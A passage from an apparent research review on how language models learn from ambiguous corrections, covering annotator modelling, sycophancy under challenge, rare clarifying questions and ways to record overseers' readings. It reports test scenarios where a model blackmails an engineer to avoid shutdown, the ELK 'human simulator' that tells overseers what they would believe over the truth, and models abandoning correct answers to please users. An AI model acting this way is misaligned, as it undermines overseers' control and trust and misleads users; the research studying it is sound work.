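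It also matters whether the model learns from examples in its prompt or through changes to its weights. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash descriptions of fictional celebrities in which the name came first, and asked it to pick the name that matched a description. The model scored almost perfectly with the whole dataset in its prompt, but close to zero after fine-tuning on the same sentences. Fine-tuning worked about as well as prompting once the training data also included inferences that a model had drawn from the data in its prompt. Their data weren't ambiguous, but the result suggests that a model may apply a correction more broadly within a conversation than after training on it.

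### Close cases and reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared examples of good behaviour with examples that also explained the behaviour. Its tests put Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper did not study underspecified questions.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations that closely resembled the tests, and in which the assistant resisted the temptation, cut the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. A dataset of only 3 million tokens, in which the assistant advised *users* on their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the tests as 85 million tokens of conversations that resembled the tests and discussed those reasons. It also led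 to better results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour.

One explanation is that the close cases fit both a general rule and a narrow one, such as "decline when the situation looks like this". Reasons make the narrow rule less plausible. Similarly, correcting a film's date and adding "because you asked about the premiere" would exclude more rules than giving the date alone. This is an argument for having annotators write down how they interpreted the question. But the responses with reasons were also better written in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

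The same work offers evidence that earlier training influences which rule a model uses. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude relied on what it had learned about AIs from fiction in situations its safety training didn't cover. In one experiment, they trained a model on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

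They also point out that a model trained on an ordinary conversation in which the assistant states an unfamiliar fact could learn either that the fact is true or that the assistant makes things up when people ask about this topic. The same two lessons are possible when a model that has never seen the date 4 November trains on the corrected film answer.

### Learning the annotator

"Answer as this annotator would" is a realistic rule for a model to learn, because a few people often produce most of a dataset. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested whether BERT, a small language model that was strong at the time, learned it from three datasets of questions and sentences written by crowdworkers.

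Telling the model who wrote each item raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs for natural language inference. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, but this gain was not statistically significant. The model could also often recognise prolific authors from the text alone. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and BERT identified that person's items with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.8 out of 1.

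Geva and colleagues then tested the model on items by authors who were absent from its training set. For all five groups of new authors on OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. New authors might write harder questions, so the researchers moved between 10% and 30% of a prolific author's items into the training set. Accuracy on that author's remaining items rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that the model had needed to learn the author's habits. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI, which has 380 authors and over 400,000 items.

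These annotators wrote the questions, so their style was visible in the input. An overseer who only corrects answers leaves no trace of their style in a user's question. The model could still learn the overseer's habits, but as rules that it applies to everyone. If one person corrects all the film questions, the rule "film dates mean premieres" may only reflect how that person interprets them. Corrections from other people would show whether the rule holds more widely, much as f(17, 5) separates the two rules in AmbiMath. Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the training and test sets.

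### Predicting the overseer instead of the truth

A model could go further and learn to predict what its overseer *believes*. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to explain why this could become dangerous. An AI guards a diamond and learns to predict what the security cameras will show. Developers then train a second part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers for simple situations they can fully understand.

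Two kinds of reporter would fit those answers perfectly. A "direct translator" reports what the AI's internal model represents as true. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the cameras would conclude. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves the cameras showing a picture of it, the direct translator would report the theft, while the human simulator would report that the diamond is safe. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that training gives the AI no reason to prefer the truth over what the questioner thinks is true, so which reporter it becomes could be close to random.

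Mistakes by the overseer can make the model even less likely to learn to tell the truth. If the overseer gave some false answers in training, a model that predicts the overseer's beliefs (a human simulator) would fit the data better than one that tells the truth. More data of the same kind would then favour the human simulator.

Favoring simplicity may not help either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss proposals to reward reporters for properties that a human simulator might lack, such as answers that vary more with the AI's internal state. But a human simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the AI's knowledge, this variant would be too.

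For underspecified questions, developers partly want the model to predict the overseer, because it has to infer which event the overseer means, such as the premiere. But the model makes an error if it also copies the overseer's false beliefs, for example by dating the premiere to 14 November because the overseer misremembers it. Predicting the overseer's answer and correctly answering the question the overseer meant give the same result whenever the overseer has the facts right, so only questions on which the overseer is wrong can distinguish the two rules.

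There is some evidence that current models do more than predict people's answers. In the test of unpublished physics problems, GPT-6 Astra disagreed with several of the specialists' answers and turned out to be right. But it hadn't trained on those specialists' corrections, so the result doesn't show what it would have learned from them.

### Giving way when challenged

To test whether a model has learned to give way, researchers ask it a question, dispute its answer and record whether the answer changes. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an early result from 2023, in which asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of classifications on average across ten models and seven tasks.

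A flip can also be an improvement, if the first answer was wrong. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both directions in small open models by replying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to their answers to multiple-choice questions. Let a be the model's accuracy before the challenge, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. The change in accuracy is

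Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

so the challenge helps if a is below c/(c + k).

When Qwen3-4B's replies were limited to 96 tokens, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% but corrected 43.2%, and accuracy rose from 66.0% to 71.7%. Tests with very short replies can therefore make a model look more submissive than it is. A system prompt that told the model not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect, though Lee tested it only with short replies.

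Other small models did much worse. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model, when challenged, abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers and corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. By Lee's formula, at these rates, challenges lower the accuracy of any model that starts above about 25%.

The best current evidence for larger models comes from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), which tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The study replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection and counted only the extra changed answers that the objection caused. On moral questions, the kind of objection that had more effect depended on the model. GPT-5 mini changed 38.1% more of its answers when the user stated the opposite view, but only 4.7% more when the user mildly disputed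 the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1% and 21.7%. Both kinds of objection had little effect on Claude Opus 5.

Another test used arithmetic problems, where it is possible to check whether a changed answer is better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly responded to objections by redoing the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under most of the objections, and at least 84% of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without visible working, and was more likely to change a right answer than a wrong one. Both models often change their answers when users object, but Sonnet 4.6 behaves as if it had learned to recheck its work, and Haiku 4.5 as if it had learned to give in to the user.

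Corrections from users who are right fit both of these rules, so training on them can strengthen the wrong one. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models either to resist a user who pushed a wrong answer or to accept real evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama 3.1 8B to resist made it give way to wrong answers 32.9 points less often, but also made it correct itself about 50 points less often when shown evidence. On mathematics problems, training it to accept evidence made it correct itself 15.0 points more often, but also made it give way 11.7 points more often.

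Training on both kinds of example should separate the rules, because the examples call for different behaviour. It did help, but no model improved in both respects on all four datasets. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same neurons and attention heads drive both behaviours, which may be why it is hard to train a model in one without the other.

Models may learn to give way to users before preference training, the stage that often gets the blame. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models were on average already as sycophantic as the finished versions. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On the test that counts abandoned right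 answers, it lowered the score for two of the three models.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) followed 30 models through 741 checkpoints and found that the questions on which a model yields most depend mainly on its own training after pretraining.

Most of these tests use questions with one right answer, so they don't show what a model does when the user has a different reading in mind. However, Huang and Zhang found that objections had much larger effects on moral questions where a model's repeated answers were divided. If the same holds for underspecified questions, models will be especially quick to change their answers. When a user objects that the Harry Potter film came out on 4 November, a model that gives way will probably apologise for a mistake it didn't make, while one that rechecks could find that its date and the user's are both correct and say which event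 each belongs to.

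## Why models tend to answer without mentioning the ambiguity

A user would have no reason to object to the film's date if the model had given both dates or asked which one the user meant. Models rarely ask, even about questions they would classify as ambiguous if prompted to judge. Researchers often attribute this to preference training, and some experiments support that explanation, but pretraining text, benchmarks and product instructions could also discourage models from asking.

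### Recognising ambiguity and asking about it

Su and Cardie tested the two abilities separately on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, of which the dataset labels 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. In one test, ten models simply responded to the questions, and a judge model, GPT-5 nano, recorded whether each reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. In the other, a prompt defined ambiguity and told the models to decide whether each question was ambiguous. Su and Cardie ran both tests with and without Wikipedia passages about the question, and the table gives the results without them.

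| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
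| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions. None asked about more than 4.9% of them, and seven answered more than 95%. Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing".

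The models recognize ambiguity less reliably than "knowing" suggests, because most of them also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished the two kinds. If we average each model's accuracy on the two kinds, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gets 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the "clear" questions probably have a second reading that the crowdworkers missed. But GPT-4.1 also called 52% of the rewritten questions ambiguous, even though each of those isolates a single reading. Asking models about ambiguity seems to lead them to find it in many clear questions too. A model that asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous would annoy many people whose questions were already clear.

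The Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking clarifying questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable, and don't check the passages for other readings of it.

The experiment counts a reply that gives both the premiere and the general release as a direct answer, so the results show that models rarely ask but not how often they pick one meaning without saying so. GPT-5 nano's labels are also inconsistent. It labeled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question and none as refusals, yet it put only 91.7% in the category for answers with neither a question nor a refusal. Even if all the inconsistently labeled replies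 contained a question, GPT-4.1 would have asked less than a tenth of the time.

All ten models were at least a year old when the study appeared in May 2026. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from programming.

### What guessing costs coding agents

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the 419 tasks in *ClarifyCodeBench* by taking fully described programming problems and deleting one to three necessary details from each. For every deleted detail, they wrote a key question and its answer. They prompted the model to ask one question at a time if it noticed an ambiguity, and otherwise to write the program. Tasks needed 1.65 questions on average.

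| Model | Solved with the full description | Solved with details deleted and a chance to ask | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 41.1% | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% | 38.2% | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 50.0% | 34.3% | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 39.1% | 1.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 29.8% | 2.22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 27.7% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0% | 27.2% | 1.26 |

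Every model scored between 7.8 and 19.8 points lower when details were missing. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for those details less than half as often as they needed to. Longer reasoning slightly improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's results when descriptions were complete but worsened them when details were missing. Fang and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model work out a reading it has already chosen but doesn't prompt it to ask for another.

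Asking more questions isn't enough by itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions than the tasks required and still lost 14 points, because many of its questions missed the deleted details. One of the benchmark's scores measures whether a model asks the key questions and how early. A key question asked in round i earns 1/log₂(i + 1), and the total is divided by the best possible total, so asking every key question straight away scores 1. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best with 0.30, and GPT-5 scored 0.21. When a task lacked two details, no model asked about both more than 8% of the time.

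The benchmark may be a little unfair to the models. If a model's question didn't match one on the annotators' list, the reply said there was no ambiguity on that point, which could mislead a model that had asked something sensible. Some of the lost points also seem to come from ordinary mistakes. In one published example, the only deletion from the task is a sample showing that ABC becomes ABCBA. The task still asks for the *shortest* palindrome that begins with a given string, so the model's program, which would print ABCCBA, is wrong under the only reasonable reading.

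In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much missing information hurts coding agents' performance in larger software projects. They had GPT-4o shorten the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified into vague summaries. The agents then worked from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary with instructions to question a simulated user who had the full report.

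Agents that asked questions fixed up to 74% more bugs than agents given the summary alone. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of the performance it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B recovered 54%. Asking didn't save the agents effort, though. Claude Sonnet 4 took about 75 steps per bug when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't.

OpenAI later found faults in many of this benchmark's tests, but the researchers used the same tests for all three conditions, so the faults probably don't explain the gap. The simulated user is a bigger concern, because it also had information about which files needed changing, which real users often lack. In both coding studies, the researchers removed information, so most of the tasks resemble asking when "the film" came out without naming it. The studies therefore provide less evidence about requests that are complete but can be read in two ways.

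### Misunderstandings in ordinary conversations

The largest study of real use is *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford analysis of 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic analyzed the conversations with Clio, its privacy-preserving tool, using questions the researchers had written. The researchers received grouped results and never saw the conversations.

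About half of the conversations (49.7%) contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. A vague request combined with a misreading by the model caused the friction in 42.0% of these conversations, and a vague request alone caused it in another 18.8%. Vague requests therefore contributed to friction in about 30% of all conversations.

When friction occurred, users tried to repair the misunderstanding directly in 49.7% of cases, for example by correcting the output or adding detail. So roughly a quarter of all conversations contained a correction that could either fix a mistake or reveal which reading the user meant, but Shao and colleagues don't separate the two.

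The 30% figure is a poor measure of how often Claude guessed. The definition of friction includes clarification loops, so a useful question from Claude could count as friction. But a user who never notices that Claude answered a different reading of their question shows no visible friction. The study also leaves out Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where a wrong guess can waste hours of work.

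Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, used a language model to label older conversations from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. The chatbots asked for clarification in about 2% of their turns, and users repaired a misunderstanding in 18% of theirs.

More clarifying questions might not have prevented the repairs. The same study included conversations in which a person played the assistant, and those assistants also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, yet their users made repairs in just 3%. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but people may avoid misunderstandings mostly by other means, such as follow-up questions, which the chatbots hardly ever asked.

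### How comparing single replies could discourage questions

The most common explanation starts with how developers collect preferences. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) offer it as a conjecture in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*.

Suppose a rater sees two possible replies to the question about the Harry Potter film, "4 November 2001" and "Do you mean the premiere or the general release?" The conversation stops there, so the rater never sees the answer that the second reply would have led to. If the rater was thinking of the premiere, the date looks correct and the clarifying question looks like an unnecessary delay. A rater who doesn't know that there are two dates may not understand why the model asked.

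Now suppose that 70% of raters mean the premiere and choose the date, and the other 30% choose the clarifying question. A Bradley–Terry reward model will score the date higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If a model starts out equally likely to give either reply and is trained on these scores with the penalty of 0.1 used earlier for the Annie question, the odds in favour of the date become e^(0.85/0.1), or nearly 5,000 to 1. The trained model therefore almost never asks, even though 30% of raters chose the question.

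For users, the comparison comes out differently. A user who answers the clarifying question gets the right date every time, at the cost of one more message, and the guess is right for only 70% of users. Herlihy and colleagues express this as a difference between two objectives. With x for the question, z for the reading and y for a reply, preference training maximises the average of

U(z, x, y₁)

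where U is how useful the reply seems and y₁ is the only reply the rater sees. What the user cares about is

U(z, x, y₁, u₁, y₂, …)

where u₁ is the user's response to the first reply and y₂ is the model's next one. A clarifying question earns its value through y₂, which the first formula leaves out. The two averages also run over different people. Raters have to imagine what someone else wanted, and may picture readings in different proportions from the users.

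Judge models would add to the effect, since they too tend to score clarifying replies below direct ones.

Herlihy and colleagues' data fit this account but don't test it. A classifier marked more than 23% of 600 real chatbot queries as missing something important, and GPT-4 mostly answered such queries directly, although it asked more often as more information was missing. In simulations where users wanted recommendations, a prompt that encouraged clarifying questions led to better results on vague requests, so GPT-4 had been asking those simulated users too little. The researchers couldn't tell whether single-reply comparisons were the reason, because they had no version of GPT-4 without that training. Su and Cardie also blame the reward for their results without testing that explanation.

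### Evidence from training experiments

Finding a cause requires changing the training and seeing what happens. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) did this with Mistral 7B, a small open model, in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They took emotional support conversations and had the model write the supporter's next message at each point. They compared where the model and the human supporter asked clarifying or follow-up questions, or acknowledged what the other person had said.

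The researchers saved ten versions of the model during supervised fine-tuning and ten more during direct preference optimization. The model's agreement with the human supporters, measured by Cohen's kappa, showed no trend during fine-tuning but fell for all three kinds of message during preference optimization. The correlation between the amount of preference training and agreement was −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.70 for follow-up questions.

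A likely reason is that the preference data favor replies without questions. Only 13.77% of the preferred replies contained a question of any kind, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. These preferences were synthetic, but the pattern also appeared in Llama models trained on a mixture of human feedback datasets. Direct preference optimization reduced how often those models used the three kinds of message by an average of 12.1%, and reduced their agreement with people by 42.5%.

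This is the best causal evidence that preference training plays a part, but it supports a narrower claim than people usually draw from it. Agreement measures whether the model asks at the same points as a person, not how often it asks. Mistral's clarifying questions went from 0.47% of messages to 0.93%, though both figures are too uncertain to show a real increase. Its follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0%.

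We also can't tell from the experiment whether showing raters only a single reply causes the preference against questions. The raters' tastes or the choice of prompts could also produce it. A direct test would vary only whether raters see the next turn of the conversation, as some newer methods for collecting preferences allow.

### Pretraining, benchmarks and instructions

Models may ask rarely because the text they learned from contains few clarifying questions. The 2025 study by Shaikh and colleagues points out that models tend to follow instructions even without training to do so, probably because pretraining text includes many articles of that type. The Mistral results give this explanation some support, because most of the gap between the model and the human supporters existed before any preference training. At that stage, the model asked clarifying questions in 0.47% of its messages,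 compared with 3.05% for the humans.

However, supervised fine-tuning had come first, on a dataset in which the assistant asked a question of any kind in only 11.83% of examples. Agreement with people didn't change during that stage, so it is a less likely cause, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate its effect from that of pretraining.

Benchmarks could matter too, because developers use them to choose between versions of a model. *ClarifyCodeBench* and *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) point out that the standard programming benchmarks use complete, well-defined descriptions. A model gains nothing by asking a question on such a test, and it fails the task if nobody replies. Asking also gains nothing in RLVR when the automatic check accepts only a finished answer. A clarifying question then earns a reward of 0, as a wrong answer does, so even a guess that is right one time in ten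 earns more on average.

I haven't seen this explanation tested, but it would account for the behaviour of Qwen 3 Coder in *Ambig-SWE*. The model fixed bugs about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 when it had the full reports, but never asked a question unless the instructions required it to. Vijayvargiya and colleagues noticed that it seemed to follow a fixed routine for this kind of task, and that it looked for files again after the simulated user had told it where they were.

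Product instructions are easier to test because researchers can change them without retraining the model. Another part of *Ambig-SWE* gave agents either a full bug report or a vague summary. A neutral instruction told them they could ask if anything was unclear, and a strong one told them asking was critical to success. The table shows how often they asked within the first three turns.

| Model | Vague summary, neutral | Vague summary, strong | Full report, neutral | Full report, strong |
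|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 82% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 90% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 34% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 6% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 94% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Instructions clearly affect how often models ask questions, and the effect was large for Claude Sonnet 3.5. But only Claude Sonnet 4 asked more often about vague summaries and less often about full reports. The other two Claude models also became better overall at telling the two apart, but they asked more needless questions about full reports. Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly everything, complete or not, and DeepSeek-V2 asked less when the instruction was stronger. The 2023 study by Shaikh and colleagues found something similar with GPT-3.5. A prompt that encouraged questions nearly quadrupled its follow-up questions, but it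 still didn't ask clarifying questions at the points where people did.

Models do better when they are told to ask questions only in conversations likely to need them. In the 2025 study, a separate model predicted from the user's first message whether the conversation would need a clarifying or follow-up question. If so, it added an instruction to ask one. Llama 3.1 8B then responded appropriately to 54% of the test prompts, while the unmodified models averaged 23%. The small model could evidently ask questions but needed help deciding when to ask them.

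A company that tells its agent to work without interrupting the user will probably get even fewer questions. Such an instruction can't be the main reason for the results above, though, because models rarely asked questions even without one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked roughly one question for every three or four tasks even when told to ask about any ambiguity it found.

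## Recording which reading the overseer had in mind

Getting a model to ask more questions doesn't repair the corrections it has already learned from. If an overseer changes 16 November to 4 November and stores only the new date, nobody can recover what the overseer took "came out" to mean. Developers can avoid this by collecting more than the date. The table compares what the training data for the film question would contain under three such methods and under an ordinary correction.

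| Method | What the training data contain |
|---|---|
| Ordinary correction | The question and 4 November |
| Added context | The question, a note that the asker means the premiere, and 4 November |
| Every annotator's label | The question, seven labels of 4 November and three of 16 November, each with an annotator number |
| Several reference answers | The question, 4 November for the premiere and 16 November for the general release |

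Two further methods change the rules that overseers follow, or let the learner question its teacher.

### Adding the context before judging

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits the overseer's job into two steps. The overseer first decides on the context, such as who is asking and why, and then chooses between two responses given that context. The reward model trains on the question, the context and the choice.

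They show that a reward model's error splits in a similar way. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two responses, c the context the overseer had in mind and ĉ the context the model guesses. A hat on Δ marks the model's estimate. Then

|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it were given the context. The second is the effect of guessing the wrong context. Suppose an overseer who means the premiere values the answer "4 November" one point above "16 November". A reward model puts the difference at 0.8 for the premiere and −0.8 for the general release, so its estimates are fairly accurate in both contexts. If it guesses that the overseer means the general release, its error is 1.8, of which 0.2 comes from estimating the difference imperfectly and 1.6 from guessing the wrong context.

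A model trained on the film question with the note attached learns that the premiere was on 4 November, and probably won't change its date for the general release. But it doesn't learn how often people mean the premiere, because the note already specifies that reading. Users won't supply such a note, so developers also have to train the model to predict it from the original question. For that they need notes from many overseers and the original wording of the questions. If they keep only a clearer version of the film question, the model may go on reading "came out" as before.

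The method works only if models use the context. To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in pairs. The examples in a pair share a prompt and two responses, but their contexts reverse which response is preferred. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student of nutrition should prefer the response about vitamins and history, and a student entering a business competition should prefer the one about sales. Each context is either a one-sentence criterion or a scenario that implies one.

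| Judge | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 52% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 51% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on such pairs | 51% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People, on 100 examples | Not tested | 97.0% | 95.0% |

The trained model's scores overstate its ability, because its training and test data came from the same generator. In a harder test, the judges were told to favour bad responses in 1,000 real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot replies. A judge that followed this instruction would disagree with most of the original votes, but GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 39.3% of them and Llama 3 Instruct 8B with 69.8%. Storing a note with each correction therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

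It also matters when the overseer writes the note. GPT-4 wrote contexts for the Chatbot Arena comparisons, and the trained 7B model then predicted the votes. With contexts based on the prompt and the two responses, its accuracy was 78.1%, barely above the 77.2% it reached without any context. When GPT-4 was also given the winning response, accuracy rose to 90.9%. Some of those contexts may have captured the voter's real reason, but others may simply have given away the winner. For example, a note saying only that the preferred answer is 4 November would make the label easy to predict without explaining the preference. Overseers should probably write down their reading before they see any answers.

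Writing a note for every question takes a lot of work, but a single description of the user may cover many questions. In a simulation by Pitis and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo inferred a useful description from 32 of a user's choices. Using it raised prediction accuracy from 52.8% to 76.2%, compared with 80.3% for the true description. However, the users were artificial and designed to have stable tastes.

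Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested added context with human judges in *Contextualized Evaluations*. They took 1,881 benchmark queries that three models all labeled as needing more context, and used models to write follow-up questions and answers for them. For "Is coffee good for you?", the added context might be that the user has hypertension. The judges compared responses from three pairs of models on 100 queries per pair.

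With context, the average share of judges who sided with the majority rose by 2.7 to 8.7 points, but only the largest of the six increases was statistically significant. For model judges, the share rose by 2.7 to 10.9 points, and every increase was significant.

Context also changed which model the judges preferred. Without it, they preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 48.8% to 40.2%. When the judges and both models had the context, the judges preferred GPT-4o by 52.8% to 33.0%. When only the judges had it, they still preferred Gemini, so the reversal seems to reflect how well GPT-4o adapted its responses to the context more than any improvement in how the judges evaluated the original responses. The study mostly covers open-ended requests. GPT-4o classified just 1.9% of the original 3,580 queries as open to several interpretations, and 18.3% as missing essential information.

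### Keeping every annotator's label

Annotators who supply only a label don't have to describe their reading. Developers instead ask several people the same question, keep all the answers and record who gave each one.

Merging those answers can produce labels that match no one's reading. Suppose most annotators of one film mean the premiere, while most annotators of another, a different group, mean the general release. The majority labels then switch between the two meanings, even if each annotator is consistent. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes this problem in hate-speech data, where a majority vote can label one sentence hateful and a very similar one harmless. It proposes a model that predicts each annotator's label separately. The model matched or beat the baselines on seven subjective tasks, and its measure of uncertainty tracked disagreement between annotators better than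 the usual measures did.

Predicting each annotator's labels separately is hard when each has labelled only a few examples. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and makes one prediction per group. On subjective language tasks, this outperformed both majority voting and models of individuals, and it took less computation to train than a model for each annotator. In the film data, one group might be people who think of premieres.

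The best comparison of such methods is a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements. The first, in 2021, covered language and image tasks, and the second, in 2023, focused on subjective texts such as hate speech. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third, which drew 15 teams and used four datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and natural language inference. Teams could predict the distribution of labels for an item (a soft label) or the label each annotator gave.

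The three systems that best predicted distributions first predicted individual annotators' labels and then combined them. The overall winner included examples of an annotator's earlier labels in a language model's prompt, which helped a lot. Adding the annotator's demographic details made almost no difference, although another team found that nationality and ethnicity improved its smaller model.

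Individual annotators remained hard to predict when there were many of them. In the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, the winner got 28.9% of their labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always predicting the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. In the inference dataset, VariErr NLI, which had only four annotators, the best system got 12.4% wrong, compared with 34.5% for the most common label. All three leading systems also used the annotators' written reasons, and we can't tell from the competition how much of the difference came from those.

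For the film question, training on the ten dates alone can teach a model to give 4 November a probability of 70%. The distribution doesn't show that the two dates belong to different events, and the distributional reward model for disputed preferences has the same limit. If each answer is labelled with its annotator's number and the data includes enough other films, the model could also learn that annotator 3 gives general release dates, and predict annotator 3's answer for a film it hasn't seen.

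A new user has no annotator number. Leonardelli and colleagues note that every annotator in their test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test prediction for unseen annotators. A model would need a few of the new user's answers, or would have to ask the user.

Annotators can also give the same label while reading the question differently. If they are asked what *year* the film came out, one who means the premiere and one who means the general release both write 2001. Jayaweera and Dorr discuss this pattern, known as within-label variation, in natural language inference. Adding annotators would make the agreement look stronger without revealing the two readings.

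### Accepting several reference answers

An overseer can also list every answer that is correct under some reading, as the crowdworkers did for AmbigQA. The model then trains on all of them, or gets a reward for matching any one. The overseer's work is mostly searching, which takes longer than correcting a date and requires a second person to find what the first missed.

This means 16 November no longer counts as an error, but it may not change which date the model gives. Suppose a model answers 16 November 80% of the time, 4 November 10% and something false 10%, and gets a reward of 1 for either correct date. If training removes every false answer, the model will say 16 November 89% of the time and 4 November 11%, because equally rewarded answers keep their starting ratio under the usual penalty. The model still gets the full reward for picking one reading without saying so.

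The list should also match each answer to its reading. If the answer key accepts both dates without labels, a program that looks only for a date will reward a model that puts the *premiere* on 16 November. Storing an unambiguous version of the question beside each date lets the program test the two facts separately. Developers who want the model to mention both dates have to reward answers that include both.

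The record can also show whether each person accepts both answers or different people want different ones. In the inference dataset from the competition, annotators could choose more than one label, and the organisers stored the share who chose each label separately. For the film, both dates would get 100% if every annotator accepted either, and 50% if half accepted only the premiere and half only the general release. A single distribution that must add up to 100% would be 50/50 in both cases.

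### Tightening the rules that overseers apply

Developers can instead choose the reading in advance, for example with a guideline that "came out" means the first public showing. This adds little work per label once someone has written and tested the rule. But unless the training data include the rule, the model gets only the dates and may learn the convention as if all users shared it.

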